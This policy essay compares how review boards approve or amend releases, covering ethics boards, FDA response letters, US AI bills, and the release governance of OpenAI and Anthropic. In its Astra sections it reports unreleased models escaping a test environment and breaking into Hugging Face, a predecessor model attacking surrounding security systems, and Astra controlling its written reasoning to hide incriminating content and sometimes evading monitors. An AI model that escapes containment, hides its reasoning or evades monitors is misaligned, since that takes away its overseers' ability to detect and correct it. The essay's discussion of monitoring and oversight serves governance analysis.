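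After approving a study, the board can still suspend it, and the doctor needs the board's permission for any changes except those needed to remove an immediate danger. The hospital's managers can cancel an approved study, but they cannot go ahead with one the board has disapproved.

Two smaller rules restrict how a board can disapprove a study. For some low-risk studies, a single member can approve the study or require changes on the board's behalf, but disapproval requires a full meeting. The Code of Federal Regulations also requires a board that disapproves a study to give its reasons in writing and let the researcher respond. If the board instead requires changes, it must list them in writing but doesn't have to give reasons for them.

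### How much boards change and how often they disagree

The best-known evidence comes from researchers who had to submit one study to many boards. In *Impact of Institutional Review Board Practice Variation on Observational Health Services Research*, Green, Lowery and colleagues (2006) described what happened when they sought approval for an observational study, which tested no treatment, at 43 Department of Veterans Affairs sites.

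| Decision on the same study | Sites |
|---|---|
| Exempt from review | 1 |
| Approved for a quicker, expedited review | 10 |
| Full review required | 31 |
| Rejected as too risky | 1 |

About three-quarters of the sites required at least one resubmission, and some required as many as six. But only 12 percent asked for any change to the study's substance or procedures. Most of the other requested changes concerned the wording of the consent form. Approval took between 52 and 798 days, with a median of 286, and the research team spent about 4,680 hours on the process, more than two years of full-time work for one person.

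These figures come from a single study in one health system two decades ago, written by the people who had to do the paperwork. *Problematic Variation in Local Institutional Review of a Multicenter Genetic Epidemiology Study* (McWilliams and colleagues, 2003) also found disagreement among boards. It followed a genetic study of cystic fibrosis through 31 boards, and their ratings of its risk ranged from minimal to high.

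Since January 2020, federal rules have required most federally funded studies at several American sites to use a single board. This saves a great deal of time, but researchers no longer find out what the other 42 boards would have said, so an eccentric decision is harder to recognise. A company with one release board would also find it harder to recognise an eccentric decision.

### Do boards know enough to rewrite a study?

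Carl Schneider, a law professor, argues in *The Censor's Hand* (2015) that ethics boards do more harm than good. Few members of any board know the field of the study they are reviewing, and the standards they apply are vague. Their incentives are also lopsided, because people will blame a board that approves a study in which somebody dies, but hardly anyone will notice a useful study that a board delayed or discouraged.

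In *My IRB Nightmare* (2017), the psychiatrist who writes as Scott Alexander describes trying to check the accuracy of a bipolar disorder questionnaire that the hospital was already giving to patients. The ethics board insisted that patients sign the consent form in pen, but the ward didn't allow patients to have pens in case they used them as weapons. Alexander eventually gave up on the study. This is one frustrated researcher's account, but it shows how a sensible rule about signatures can become absurd when the people applying it don't know the setting.

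Defenders of the boards reply that boards have to review a study's design to judge its ethics. If a trial is too small or too badly designed to answer its question, its participants take a risk for nothing. Federal rules require boards to make sure that researchers minimise risk by using procedures consistent with sound research design.

The reply is right that boards have to ask about design, but that doesn't mean they should write the design. A member with no training in statistics can reasonably ask how the doctor chose 200 participants and find someone qualified to judge the answer, but would have little basis for insisting on 300.

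Frequent revisions do not guarantee that a board will catch the most important problem. The SUPPORT trial compared two ranges of oxygen levels for about 1,300 premature babies, and boards at more than twenty institutions approved it. In 2013 the Office for Human Research Protections concluded that the consent forms had not properly described the risks, which included blindness and death. Many doctors and ethicists thought the office was wrong, and the dispute was never really settled. If the office was right, all of those boards reviewed the wording of a consent form and missed its most serious fault.

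This suggests that a release board should state the problem and the result it wants, and be much more cautious about specifying the remedy. For example, directors can reasonably say that testers get past the coding agent's filter too often, but they have less basis for telling the engineers which filter to use.

### Refusing a drug with a list of defects

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does this more formally. When it decides not to approve a new drug application in its present form, it sends the company a complete response letter, which lists the specific deficiencies and, where possible, recommends how to fix them. The company can revise and resubmit the application, withdraw it, or ask for a hearing. The FDA aims to review a resubmission within two months if the changes are small and six months if they are larger.

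Neffy, a nasal spray of adrenaline for severe allergic reactions, went through this process in about eleven months. The FDA declined to approve it in September 2023 and asked for a study of repeated doses in people with nasal allergy symptoms, because an inflamed nose might absorb the drug differently. The manufacturer ran the study and resubmitted its application, which the FDA approved in August 2024. The agency had identified a gap in the evidence and the kind of test that would fill it, without needing to know how to make a better spray.

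Sacks and colleagues (2014), in *Scientific and Regulatory Reasons for Delay and Denial of FDA Approval of Initial Applications for New Drugs*, examined 302 applications submitted between 2000 and 2012. The FDA approved half of them on the first attempt. It later approved 71 of the 151 it had turned down, after a median delay of 435 days. The other 80 had not been approved when the study ended.

More recent figures cover only approved drugs. The FDA reports that it approved 50 novel drugs in 2024, 37 on the first attempt and 13 on a later one. These figures don't show how often a refusal is final, because they exclude drugs that companies abandoned.

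Neither set of figures shows that the refusals were correct. A drug that passes on the second attempt may have become safer or better tested, or it may have been good enough the first time, in which case patients waited more than a year because of paperwork. Somebody has to read the letter and compare the two applications to tell which happened.

For a long time outsiders could rarely do that, because the FDA did not publish most of the letters. Lurie and colleagues (2015) compared 61 of them with the companies' press releases, in *Comparison of Content of FDA Letters Not Approving Applications for New Drugs and Associated Public Announcements from Applicants*. In 11 cases the company issued no press release about the refusal, and in 13 others the release gave none of the letter's reasons. The FDA called for a new clinical trial of safety or efficacy in 32 of the letters, but companies mentioned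 the request in only 19 of those cases.

The FDA began publishing the letters in bulk in July 2025, starting with about 200. A conditional system can make decisions easy to trace, since it produces a dated list of the reviewer's objections and a second version that shows how the applicant responded. But a company that kept its release board's objections private would lose this advantage, and its head of product would be free to call them minor.

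### Votes on questions that the regulator writes

The FDA also uses something close to a yes-or-no rule within this conditional system. For some drugs, it asks a committee of outside experts for advice. The members discuss the evidence in public and then cast nonbinding votes on questions the agency has written.

One of these questions caused a dispute in November 2020, when a committee considered aducanumab, Biogen's drug for Alzheimer's disease. Biogen had run two large trials with nearly identical designs and stopped both early because they seemed likely to fail. A later analysis found that patients on a high dose had declined more slowly in one trial, Study 302, but patients in the other, Study 301, had not benefited.

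The FDA asked the committee whether Study 302, "viewed independently and without regard for Study 301", provided strong evidence that the drug worked. Committee members objected to disregarding Study 301, since the failure of an almost identical trial is an obvious reason to doubt the successful one. One member voted yes, eight voted no, and two were uncertain. Nobody voted yes on a later question, which asked whether, in light of the other evidence, it was reasonable to treat Study 302 as the primary evidence of effectiveness.

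The wording did not get the agency a favourable vote, so this case is poor evidence that whoever writes the question controls the answer. It is more troubling that the FDA then approved aducanumab, in June 2021, on an argument the committee had never voted on. The argument was that the drug reduced plaques in the brain and that this was reasonably likely to help patients, but an FDA official had told the members that the agency was not using plaques as a substitute for evidence of benefit. Three committee members resigned after the approval.

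The committee could reject what the agency put to it, but it could not add questions of its own, so it could not require a vote on the argument that turned out to matter. Its members could still explain their votes in a public meeting, which left a record of their objections to compare with the final decision.

Daval and colleagues (2023), in *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making on Prescription Drugs*, found that between 2010 and 2021 the FDA approved 97 percent of applications after a favourable advisory committee vote and about a third after an unfavourable one. The agency can still ask for more evidence after a favourable vote. Four months after a committee voted 16 to 6 that Neffy's benefits outweighed its risks for adults, the FDA asked the spray's manufacturer for another study.

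### What conditions do to the drafter's power

When an ethics board or the FDA finds a fault, the applicant decides how to correct it, and someone then checks the new version. This reduces the risk of approving something untested, because the applicant, who knows the product best, makes the change and can test it before anyone relies on it.

The power to set conditions also changes the bargaining. In the earlier budget example, a voter who wanted to spend 100 would approve 140 because the fallback was 60. If the voter could approve the budget on condition that the drafter cut it to 100, the drafter would accept, and the result would be the same as under free amendment.

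A complete response letter is weaker in this respect because it does not commit the reviewer to anything. The voter could reject 140 and explain that 100 would pass, but if the drafter came back with 125, the voter would still prefer it to 60 and might accept it. The FDA is under less pressure to give in than Oregon's voters were. When it rejects a drug, patients continue their existing treatments. This may be bad for some of them, but it rarely forces the agency to accept a doubtful application. The FDA also reviews new drugs every month and has a reputation to protect.

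The letter has an advantage of its own, which is that the reviewer sees the finished version before deciding. For simple changes, such as the length of the coding agent's logs, conditional approval is quicker and gives the drafter less room to bargain. For a new filter, resubmission is safer. A filter that blocks more requests for help with break-ins might also block legitimate security work, and directors who had approved it in advance would have no further say. (OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, a committee of staff, has similar options.)

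Reviewers who can set conditions may abuse that power by demanding one more change, which reviewers limited to yes or no cannot do. Such a demand takes the reviewer almost no effort but may delay the applicant by months. The clearest example is the many edits that ethics boards make to consent forms. A release board could limit this abuse by giving a reason for each condition and tying it to a standard the board had already published.

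### Three bills in Congress

In late 2026, Congress had three main bills for regulating the most advanced AI models. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), all three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating models, and let the government block dangerous ones. The bills differ in whether a developer needs permission for an ordinary release and in what else the regulator could demand.

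Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act is the closest to drug approval. A developer could not release an advanced model without the regulator's approval. Independent organisations, rather than the government, would do the testing. It is unclear from the published descriptions whether the regulator could approve a release with conditions. If it could not, a developer whose model failed would depend on the regulator's willingness to explain why.

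The FRONTIER Act exists in two versions. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, announced the first in July. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from Rep. Trahan's office, describes a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would license outside auditors and have 180 days to write minimum requirements for developers' safety frameworks, the documents in which companies set out how they manage severe risks. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the LessWrong forum, calls the bill "a visibility bill at heart", though one with an emergency authority. The bill would also have overridden some state laws.

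Trahan has since revised the bill so that it no longer overrides stronger state laws, and Obernolte has not formally joined the new version. According to Hashim and colleagues, the revised bill sets no binding federal safety standards. The regulator could therefore veto a model it considered dangerous, but the developer would set the terms of an ordinary release, which would not have to meet a federal standard first.

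The SAFE AI Act would give the regulator the widest powers. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before they were deployed to customers or internally. Models would have to meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The bill would also let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) require companies to "maintain specified levels of meaningful human oversight" and to state and keep to limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow.

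These conditions would apply to how a company develops AI, not only to a particular release. The rule on internal deployment would also cover the engineers' unfiltered use of the coding agent. Evaluators would presumably have tested the model before that use began, whether or not anyone had written a release proposal.

| | Ordinary releases | Blocking | Other requirements | Status in early December 2026 |
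|---|---|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | Need approval | Yes | Testing by independent organisations | Schiff announced its introduction on 3 December |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | No binding federal safety standards | Yes | Evaluation by independent organisations | Proposed; the July version is in committee |
| SAFE AI Act | Must meet federal standards | Yes | Human oversight and limits on capability growth | Discussion draft |

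None of these bills is close to becoming law. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records that the House referred the original FRONTIER Act to two committees on 23 July, with no later action. The announcement of the MONITOR Act, carried by Targeted News Service, came a month before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, when all unfinished bills lapse and sponsors would have to reintroduce them. The SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three with current sponsors from both parties. Its sponsors released an outline on 19 November, and in the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Don Beyer says they were still seeking advice on the text.

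If Congress passed the SAFE AI Act, most of it would not take effect for 18 months, although the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately. During those 18 months, the regulator would have roughly the same power as a board limited to yes-or-no decisions, and only over the most alarming cases.

The federal government already has some informal influence over releases. An executive order of 2 June 2026 disclaimed any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. But the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the administration's actions since April amount to a licensing system in practice. Hashim and colleagues describe the MONITOR Act as formalising what the administration already does. An informal system is harder to trace than a formal one, because a company can change a model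 after an official calls and nobody has to record who asked for what.

### What happens if the regulator is late

Reviewing releases can achieve very little if developers can go ahead when the reviewer runs out of time. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises a proposed framework for this weakness. CAISI would have to evaluate each model before release, but it could not block one, and the developer could release the model if CAISI missed its deadline. The requirement's effectiveness would therefore depend on CAISI's staffing.

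American drug law once had a similar weakness. Until 1962, a company could sell a new drug 60 days after applying unless the FDA objected or extended the review. In September 1960, Frances Kelsey, a medical officer at the agency, received an application for thalidomide, a sedative already on sale in Europe. Kelsey repeatedly told the company that its evidence was incomplete, and each new submission restarted the 60-day period. By the time the company withdrew the application in March 1962, doctors abroad had linked the drug to severe birth defects in thousands of babies. Congress changed the law that year to require FDA approval before a new drug could be sold.

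Kelsey in effect turned a deadline that favoured the applicant into a system of revision and resubmission. This worked because she was stubborn and the law happened to let the review period restart when an application was incomplete. A release board with ten days to object and no right to ask for more evidence would have neither protection.

A company's own board would still matter if any of the three bills passed, and its review could conflict with the regulator's. Suppose the directors approved the coding agent with logs kept for 30 days, and the regulator then persuaded the company to keep them for 90. Under a strict yes-or-no rule, the directors would have approved only the 30-day version, which the company no longer planned to release. The company would need to decide in advance whether the new version required another vote or whether the head of product could accept the regulator's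 terms alone.

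## OpenAI: who drafts, who advises and who decides on a release

The staff group that reviews OpenAI's releases can recommend changes to a proposal but cannot reject it. The chief executive or a delegate makes the decision. The company's directors can reverse that decision or order a different one, so they can in effect amend it, but a release does not have to wait for their vote. These rules date from April 2025, and OpenAI appears to have applied them to its GPT-6 Astra model in September 2026. It tightened the terms of that release considerably but did not say in its announcements who insisted on the changes.

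### Which releases need a review

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out how the company handles models that could contribute to "severe harm", meaning thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. It tracks capabilities in biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research, with two thresholds for each. A model at the High threshold would make an existing danger significantly worse, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing it. A model at the Critical threshold could create an unprecedented danger, so it needs safeguards during development as well.

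Much of what a release board might care about falls outside these categories. The coding agent's success in 18 of 30 simulated break-ins would matter a great deal under the framework, but its 30-day logs would matter only if they affected the risk of a major cyberattack.

The process applies to every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release. It also applies to a change in how customers use an existing model, such as a significant new feature, if the change makes earlier safety reports outdated. In unclear cases, the Safety Advisory Group, the staff body that reviews releases, decides whether the process applies. This prevents a product team from escaping review simply by calling a launch an update, but only if somebody tells the group about the launch.

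On 29 September, OpenAI added an appendix on "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra, to its safety report on the model, the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). The card's change log describes dots as using existing model and agent capabilities, but it does not record whether the advisory group considered them a new deployment.

### Two reports without a named author

Before a release, OpenAI's staff run automated tests of the model's dangerous capabilities. Each test has a score, fixed in advance, that suggests the model may have reached a threshold. The results go to the advisory group in a Capabilities Report. The group can conclude that the model has or has not crossed a threshold, or ask for a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or an attempt by experts to misuse the model. It is supposed to weigh all the evidence, not only the scores.

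The other document, the Safeguards Report, covers what OpenAI plans to do about the danger. Under OpenAI's rules, it should list the ways the release could lead to severe harm and match each to a safeguard. It should also give evidence of how well the safeguards work, estimate the remaining risk, and note any important limitations of the evidence. For the coding agent, the advisory group would learn from this report that testers got past the filter in 6 of 200 attempts and, if the report disclosed it, that they had only two weeks to try.

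The framework doesn't specify which team writes either report or who decides when to submit them. These people have much of a drafter's power, because the Safeguards Report describes a particular "proposed deployment", so somebody has chosen the customers, features and date before the advisory group starts work. The group can ask for more evidence, but it starts with a release that its colleagues already want to make.

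### What the advisory group can recommend

The group consists of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company. After reading the reports, it has three options:

- It can recommend the release, if it is confident that the safeguards reduce the risk of severe harm sufficiently.
- It can ask for further evaluation of whether the safeguards work.
- It can find the safeguards inadequate and recommend different conditions for the release, or additional or more effective safeguards.

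With the last option, the group could recommend releasing the coding agent to 500 vetted customers instead of 40,000, or tell the engineers that the filter fails too often and let them decide how to improve it. Ethics boards and the FDA do much the same. But a hospital's managers cannot go ahead with a study that its ethics board has rejected, whereas OpenAI's leadership can release a model that the advisory group considers unsafe. A group that could only vote yes or no would have more power than this one if its "no" were binding.

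The framework also asks the group to keep its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk. This may prevent the trivial edits that ethics boards are notorious for, but it could also make members hesitate to recommend a long delay, which is disruptive almost by definition.

OpenAI's leadership appoints the group's members for renewable one-year terms. It also appoints the chair, who makes any final decisions for the group. The group could therefore recommend a release that most of its members oppose, although the company is supposed to keep an internal record of the group's decision and reasoning.

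Letting decision-makers choose their advisers has some merit. In Gilligan and Krehbiel's model, advice is more informative when the adviser and the decision-maker want similar things. A chief executive might ignore a group that seemed to oppose every release. But advisers who think like the chief executive may make the same mistakes, and those who don't may expect to lose their seats after a year.

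### The chief executive's decision

"Leadership" in the framework means the chief executive or a person the chief executive designates. Leadership makes the final decision on a release, accepts any remaining risk, and provides the staff and money for safeguards. Because it makes "all final decisions," it could adopt half of a recommendation from the advisory group or write its own terms. It is therefore not limited to a yes-or-no vote, although the framework's introduction describes it as approving or rejecting the group's recommendations.

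Leadership can also decide without the advisory group. OpenAI says the group "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'", a term for blocking a vote in the US Senate by prolonging debate. The concern about delay is reasonable, since ethics boards typically took months to approve the veterans' hospital study and few companies would accept such a wait for a software release.

But the rule goes further than it needs to. OpenAI could have given the group 30 days to review a release and let leadership proceed if the group missed that deadline. The framework sets no minimum review period and does not specifically require leadership to explain why it acted alone. If the group is slow or wants more tests, a leader who wants the release can proceed without waiting for it.

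The framework contains one rule about weakening safeguards. If another developer releases a model with High or Critical capabilities and without comparable protections, OpenAI may lower its own requirements. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and conclude that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. This announcement requirement is a good example of traceability, and OpenAI could easily extend it to decisions that go against the advisory group's recommendation.

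### What the board can change

The board's Safety and Security Committee has "visibility" into the process and can review leadership's decisions and demand reports and information. Under the framework, the board may also "reverse a decision and/or mandate a revised course of action".

The text lets the directors amend a release plan freely. They could order OpenAI to limit the coding agent to 500 customers, keep its logs for 90 days, or abandon the launch. They aren't restricted to tightening the terms, so they could also overrule a cautious chief executive. They don't have to wait for a proposal either, because the committee can review a decision that nobody has brought to it. On paper, OpenAI's directors can both amend proposals and act without one, two powers that a Connecticut town meeting is usually described as lacking.

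The directors are in a weak position because the framework does not require them to vote. A release goes ahead unless they step in, much as Bloomfield's budget took effect unless enough residents turned out to reject it. To step in, they would have to learn of a problem, meet and agree on a response, perhaps within days of a launch. If they acted too late, OpenAI could switch off a model that runs on its own computers, but it could not recall one whose weights (the numbers that make up the model) it had published.

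The framework is also ambiguous about who holds the power, because the committee reviews decisions but the board can reverse them. Agreements with the attorneys general of Delaware and California in October 2025 strengthened the committee's position. Both had been reviewing OpenAI's plan to turn its business into a public benefit corporation controlled by its nonprofit foundation, and they dropped their objections in return for governance commitments. Under those commitments, the committee belongs to the foundation and can itself require safety measures, up to halting a release, even if the model meets the company's own risk thresholds. On safety questions, the corporation's directors must consider OpenAI's mission and not the financial interests of shareholders.

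The agreements let a small group of directors stop or change a release without persuading the rest of the corporation's board, but they did not require the committee to approve every launch.

| Stage | Who writes | Who may change the terms | Who may stop the release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities Report | Staff, with no team named | Nobody yet, though the advisory group may ask for more tests | Leadership |
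| Safeguards Report | Staff, with no team named | The advisory group may recommend changes | Leadership |
| Recommendation | The advisory group, whose chair has the last word | Leadership | Leadership |
| Final decision | The chief executive or a delegate | The board, or its safety committee | The board, or its safety committee |

### Which rules are in force

In August 2026, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) that OpenAI was replacing its main safety document. According to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026), most of the document dated from December 2023 and no longer fitted the systems OpenAI was building. OpenAI described the change more mildly in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), promising to "evolve" the framework to cover safeguards during training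 as well as deployment.

OpenAI does not seem to have published the new version in time for Astra. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) judged the model against the April 2025 text's definition of Critical cyber capability. Its link to the framework leads to *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the announcement of that version. On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* described a framework for its new training practices as still in progress.

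OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, covers a model's path from research through internal use to public release, with sections on containment, testing and monitoring. These are mostly engineering matters, and OpenAI could change all of them without changing who approves a launch. The latest known Preparedness Framework is Version 2, from April 2025, and its decision process probably still applies.

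OpenAI's newer *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, explains how the company complies with California's law on frontier AI and the European Union's code of practice. It covers smaller disasters than the Preparedness Framework, including a single incident that kills more than 50 people or causes $1 billion in damage. If the remaining risk is above an acceptable level, OpenAI must add further safeguards before deploying the model. If the risk is acceptable, the company must document why, drawing on the advisory group's recommendations and on outside experts where available.

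This document adds no new veto over releases. It refers readers to the same appendix of the Preparedness Framework for details of how OpenAI makes these decisions. When OpenAI (2026) announced the new document, it described the framework as still "the foundation" of its approach. The document does add a second board, that of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary, which oversees these risks for European purposes.

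The two documents also differ in who can change the rules. The advisory group, the general counsel, several heads of department and executive leadership can all propose changes to the Frontier Governance Framework. OpenAI's lawyers manage the process and must present important changes to the Safety and Security Committee and the Irish board "for oversight", which is not the same as approval. The company must then publish the changes, with reasons, within 30 days.

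Changes to the Preparedness Framework go through the same process as a release, in which the advisory group makes a recommendation and leadership decides. A chief executive who found the process inconvenient could therefore rewrite it, unless the directors intervened. By contrast, Connecticut's selectmen write the notice for a town meeting but can't rewrite the state law that limits what the notice can do.

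### How OpenAI released Astra

In the summer of 2026, unreleased OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Astra was not involved, but OpenAI was testing it around the same time and soon had reason to worry about it too.

On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold. OpenAI paused any work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. By 1 September, it had concluded that Astra was the first OpenAI model to cross the threshold. In one assessment, Astra found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected web browser and combined them into an attack. When the browser opened a file, the attack broke out of the browser and ran commands on the computer.

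OpenAI released the model on 3 September, less than four weeks after the first warning. In the meantime it had made several changes:

- It delayed parts of Astra's development and release.
- It limited the most advanced cybersecurity capabilities to a small group of testers, with wider access for defenders to follow.
- It trained the model to refuse a broader range of requests from accounts that seemed risky.
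- It added monitoring that can automatically stop the model when it appears to be taking unauthorised actions.

The tests suggest that some of this work was effective. Astra refused prompts designed to extract forbidden help with hacking 91.5 percent of the time, compared with 59 percent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also gave both models very hard hacking tasks and an opportunity to attack the surrounding security systems instead. Sol attempted such an attack in 56 percent of the tests and Astra in none.

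Astra was harder to monitor than Sol, which was an important drawback. OpenAI's monitors rely partly on reading the reasoning that a model writes out as it works. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra had more control over this reasoning than Sol did and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. When researchers told Astra to evade the monitors during certain sabotage tasks, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI took this seriously but released the model anyway, citing tests in which Astra broke safety restrictions less often than Sol did. Under the framework, the chief executive or a delegate would have had to accept the risk.

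### Did a review body change the terms?

Astra got different release conditions and stronger safeguards, which are the kinds of changes the advisory group is supposed to recommend. The group may have sent back an ambitious proposal. The engineers may instead have written a cautious one because they knew what the group would say, just as Granby's board of finance cut the budget before the first vote. Or the chief executive may have ordered the changes after the Hugging Face break-in, whatever the group thought.

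In its August and September announcements, OpenAI attributes the decisions to "we" and does not mention the advisory group or the Safety and Security Committee, so the announcements fit all of these explanations. They are good evidence that OpenAI changed the terms of the release, but no evidence that a review body made it do so.

Some of the missing information should exist inside the company, because OpenAI's framework requires it to document the advisory group's decisions. Employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, with limits for very sensitive information. For major releases, OpenAI also promises to publish its tests and its reasons for deploying the model, but it makes no specific promise to publish the group's recommendation or reveal whether leadership followed it. One sentence in each system card, stating what the group recommended and whether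 the final terms were different, would be enough to fix this.

A further problem is that OpenAI's April 2025 framework did not set the standard Astra had to meet, because OpenAI had not yet worked out what safeguards a Critical model would need. OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level, and that it would halt further development until it had specified the safeguards. Astra reached the threshold before an update appeared. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks and delayed its largest training run until 28 August, but continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls.

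OpenAI wrote the requirements it introduced in August and concluded that same month that its model met them. The company could reply that these requirements were the missing standard, and that work continued only where it met them. That is plausible, and the pauses were real and expensive. Even so, directors who wanted to influence the release would have done better to vote on the standard before the results came in than to amend the terms in the last few days. By September the product was finished, and rejecting it would have cost much more.

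### Who informs the directors

Even a board that can rewrite any decision depends on others to tell it which decisions need rewriting. The Preparedness Framework lets the Safety and Security Committee require information "from OpenAI Leadership" but describes no direct reporting line from the advisory group to the committee. The chief executive whose decision is under review may therefore also be the committee's main source of information about it. Outside experts could provide a check, but OpenAI decides whether a model needs outside testing.

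The chief executive may not know everything either. Constantin reports that OpenAI was not monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face because, according to chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, the company had underestimated what it could do. The directors could not have received a warning through any reporting line, since nobody had one to pass on.

In 2026, OpenAI and the Financial Times gave conflicting accounts of what had happened to the staff who might provide such warnings. The newspaper reported in August that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team at the end of July. The team's job was to assess catastrophic risks and design ways to contain them. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, wrote that the work had passed to senior staff in existing teams and that no single team now had the whole picture. OpenAI denied disbanding the team, but the newspaper did not withdraw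 its report. OpenAI said that research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, its head of safety.

Both sides agree that different people lead the work in each area. This could improve the reports, since a specialist in cyberattacks may understand Astra better than a general risk team. But somebody still has to notice when two moderate risks combine into a serious one, for example if a model is both good at hacking and able to hide its reasoning from monitors. On OpenAI's account, that is now presumably Jain's job. The directors would be in a stronger position if they could speak to the specialists as well as the person who summarises their work.

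Employees can also report suspected breaches of the framework under a company policy on raising concerns, and OpenAI promises to investigate these reports. But the framework doesn't require the company to pass them to the directors, who would have to ask for them. The White House accord may give the directors another source of information, because it calls for auditors who report to a committee of the board.

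### Training runs have stronger vetoes

In its September guidelines, OpenAI proposed a different kind of rule for training its models, under which a team would have to submit structured safety documentation before continuing a major training run. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026), a report on a Chinese news portal, several senior managers would read the documentation, including a head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and each would be able to veto the run. The managers in charge of the run would be responsible for the documentation, which would count in their performance reviews.

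Under the guidelines, the affected training should also pause automatically if staff do not acknowledge a high-priority safety alert in time. OpenAI had already adopted a similar practice by August. Its monitoring system alerts the safety, security and research teams when it detects a likely breach of an important security boundary, and OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert was false.

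| | Training run, under the September guidelines | Release, under the April 2025 framework |
|---|---|---|
| What a reviewer can do | Veto the run | Recommend conditions, more tests or stronger safeguards |
| If the head of safety objects | The run should not go ahead | Leadership decides |
| If reviewers do not respond | Training pauses after an unacknowledged alert | Leadership can proceed without them |

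The comparison is somewhat unfair to the release process, because the vetoes are guidelines that OpenAI was still putting into practice. The report also does not explain whether the chief executive could overrule a veto. There are also reasons to treat the two decisions differently. A team can pause a training run for a day without breaking a promise to customers, and the Hugging Face break-in had shown how much damage a model can do before its release.

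Still, the proposed training rule is a form of yes-or-no vote, and it would give the head of safety more power than the advisory group has over releases. If the head of safety had a similar veto over the coding agent, they could block it until testers got past the filter less often. The head of product would have to offer a better filter or persuade the head of safety that the current one was good enough. Under the April 2025 framework, the head of product could persuade the chief executive instead.

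## Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the Microsoft–OpenAI safety board

At Anthropic, the chief executive and one designated staff member decide whether a model's risks are acceptable, and the directors normally hear afterwards. Google has a forum that approves model releases, but little is public about how it works. Microsoft and OpenAI set up a joint board to review models before release, and Microsoft reportedly tested GPT-4 on the public without the board's approval. Anthropic had a similar but less visible problem when it found that some contractors had been using its models without the filters its risk assessment relied on. A rule about amendment would not have helped in either case, because the reviewers had not approved what people were using.

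### Who decides at Anthropic

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers catastrophic risks. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July. The policy centres on a Risk Report, which the company publishes every three to six months. The report covers every model Anthropic has released and some it uses only internally.

Anthropic's experts assess the risks and draft the report. Colleagues, and usually some outsiders, then look for weaknesses in it. The draft and their comments go to the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy. These two decide whether the assessment is adequate and settle "any downstream deployment or development plans". Only then do they send the report, the comments and their decision to the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees with no financial stake in the company.

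Stokel-Walker found Anthropic's prospectus unclear about who has the final say over a dangerous model. The policy is clearer, but it has no rule for a disagreement between the two decision-makers, the chief executive and the officer. The chief executive would probably prevail, because the officer is an employee.

Many releases fall between two Risk Reports. Anthropic must publish a further analysis if a new model is significantly more capable than those it has already analysed, and can put this analysis in the model's system card. The officer makes the final judgment on how the model affects the last Risk Report, and also approves "relevant" deployment decisions. The policy doesn't mention conditional approval, but an officer who can refuse approval can presumably ask for changes first.

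### When the directors and trustees vote

The board and the trust must both explicitly approve the Risk Report in one situation. This is when Anthropic concludes that AI systems like its own impose a high risk on the world, but wants to continue because its rivals' models would be dangerous anyway, and that comparison plays a "major role" in the decision.

The policy comes close to a yes-or-no rule, since it provides for approval but not for rewriting the report or adding conditions. Those who draft the report may also control whether a vote happens. The policy does not specify who judges whether the comparison played a major role, and it leaves "judgment calls on policy interpretation" to the Responsible Scaling Officer, whose decision the vote would review.

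The directors can influence a release in other ways, because a company's board can ordinarily instruct or replace its chief executive, and nothing in the policy removes that power. But the policy has no procedure for a director to propose, for example, that the coding agent go to 500 customers instead of 40,000. OpenAI's framework, by contrast, expressly lets the directors order a different course of action.

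The trustees have limited power to set the agenda. Since April 2026, they have been able to require an outside review of any part of a Risk Report, and Anthropic needs their approval for its choice of reviewers, according to its log of changes to the policy (Anthropic, 2026). However, the policy gives them no way to put a release to a vote.

Their greatest power is over who sits on the board. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the trust generally elects and removes a majority of the directors, while a company owned by the founders holds 50.1 percent of the votes for the others. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz interprets the filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust. Even if they could not, replacing directors would be a slow way to change the terms of a release due next week.

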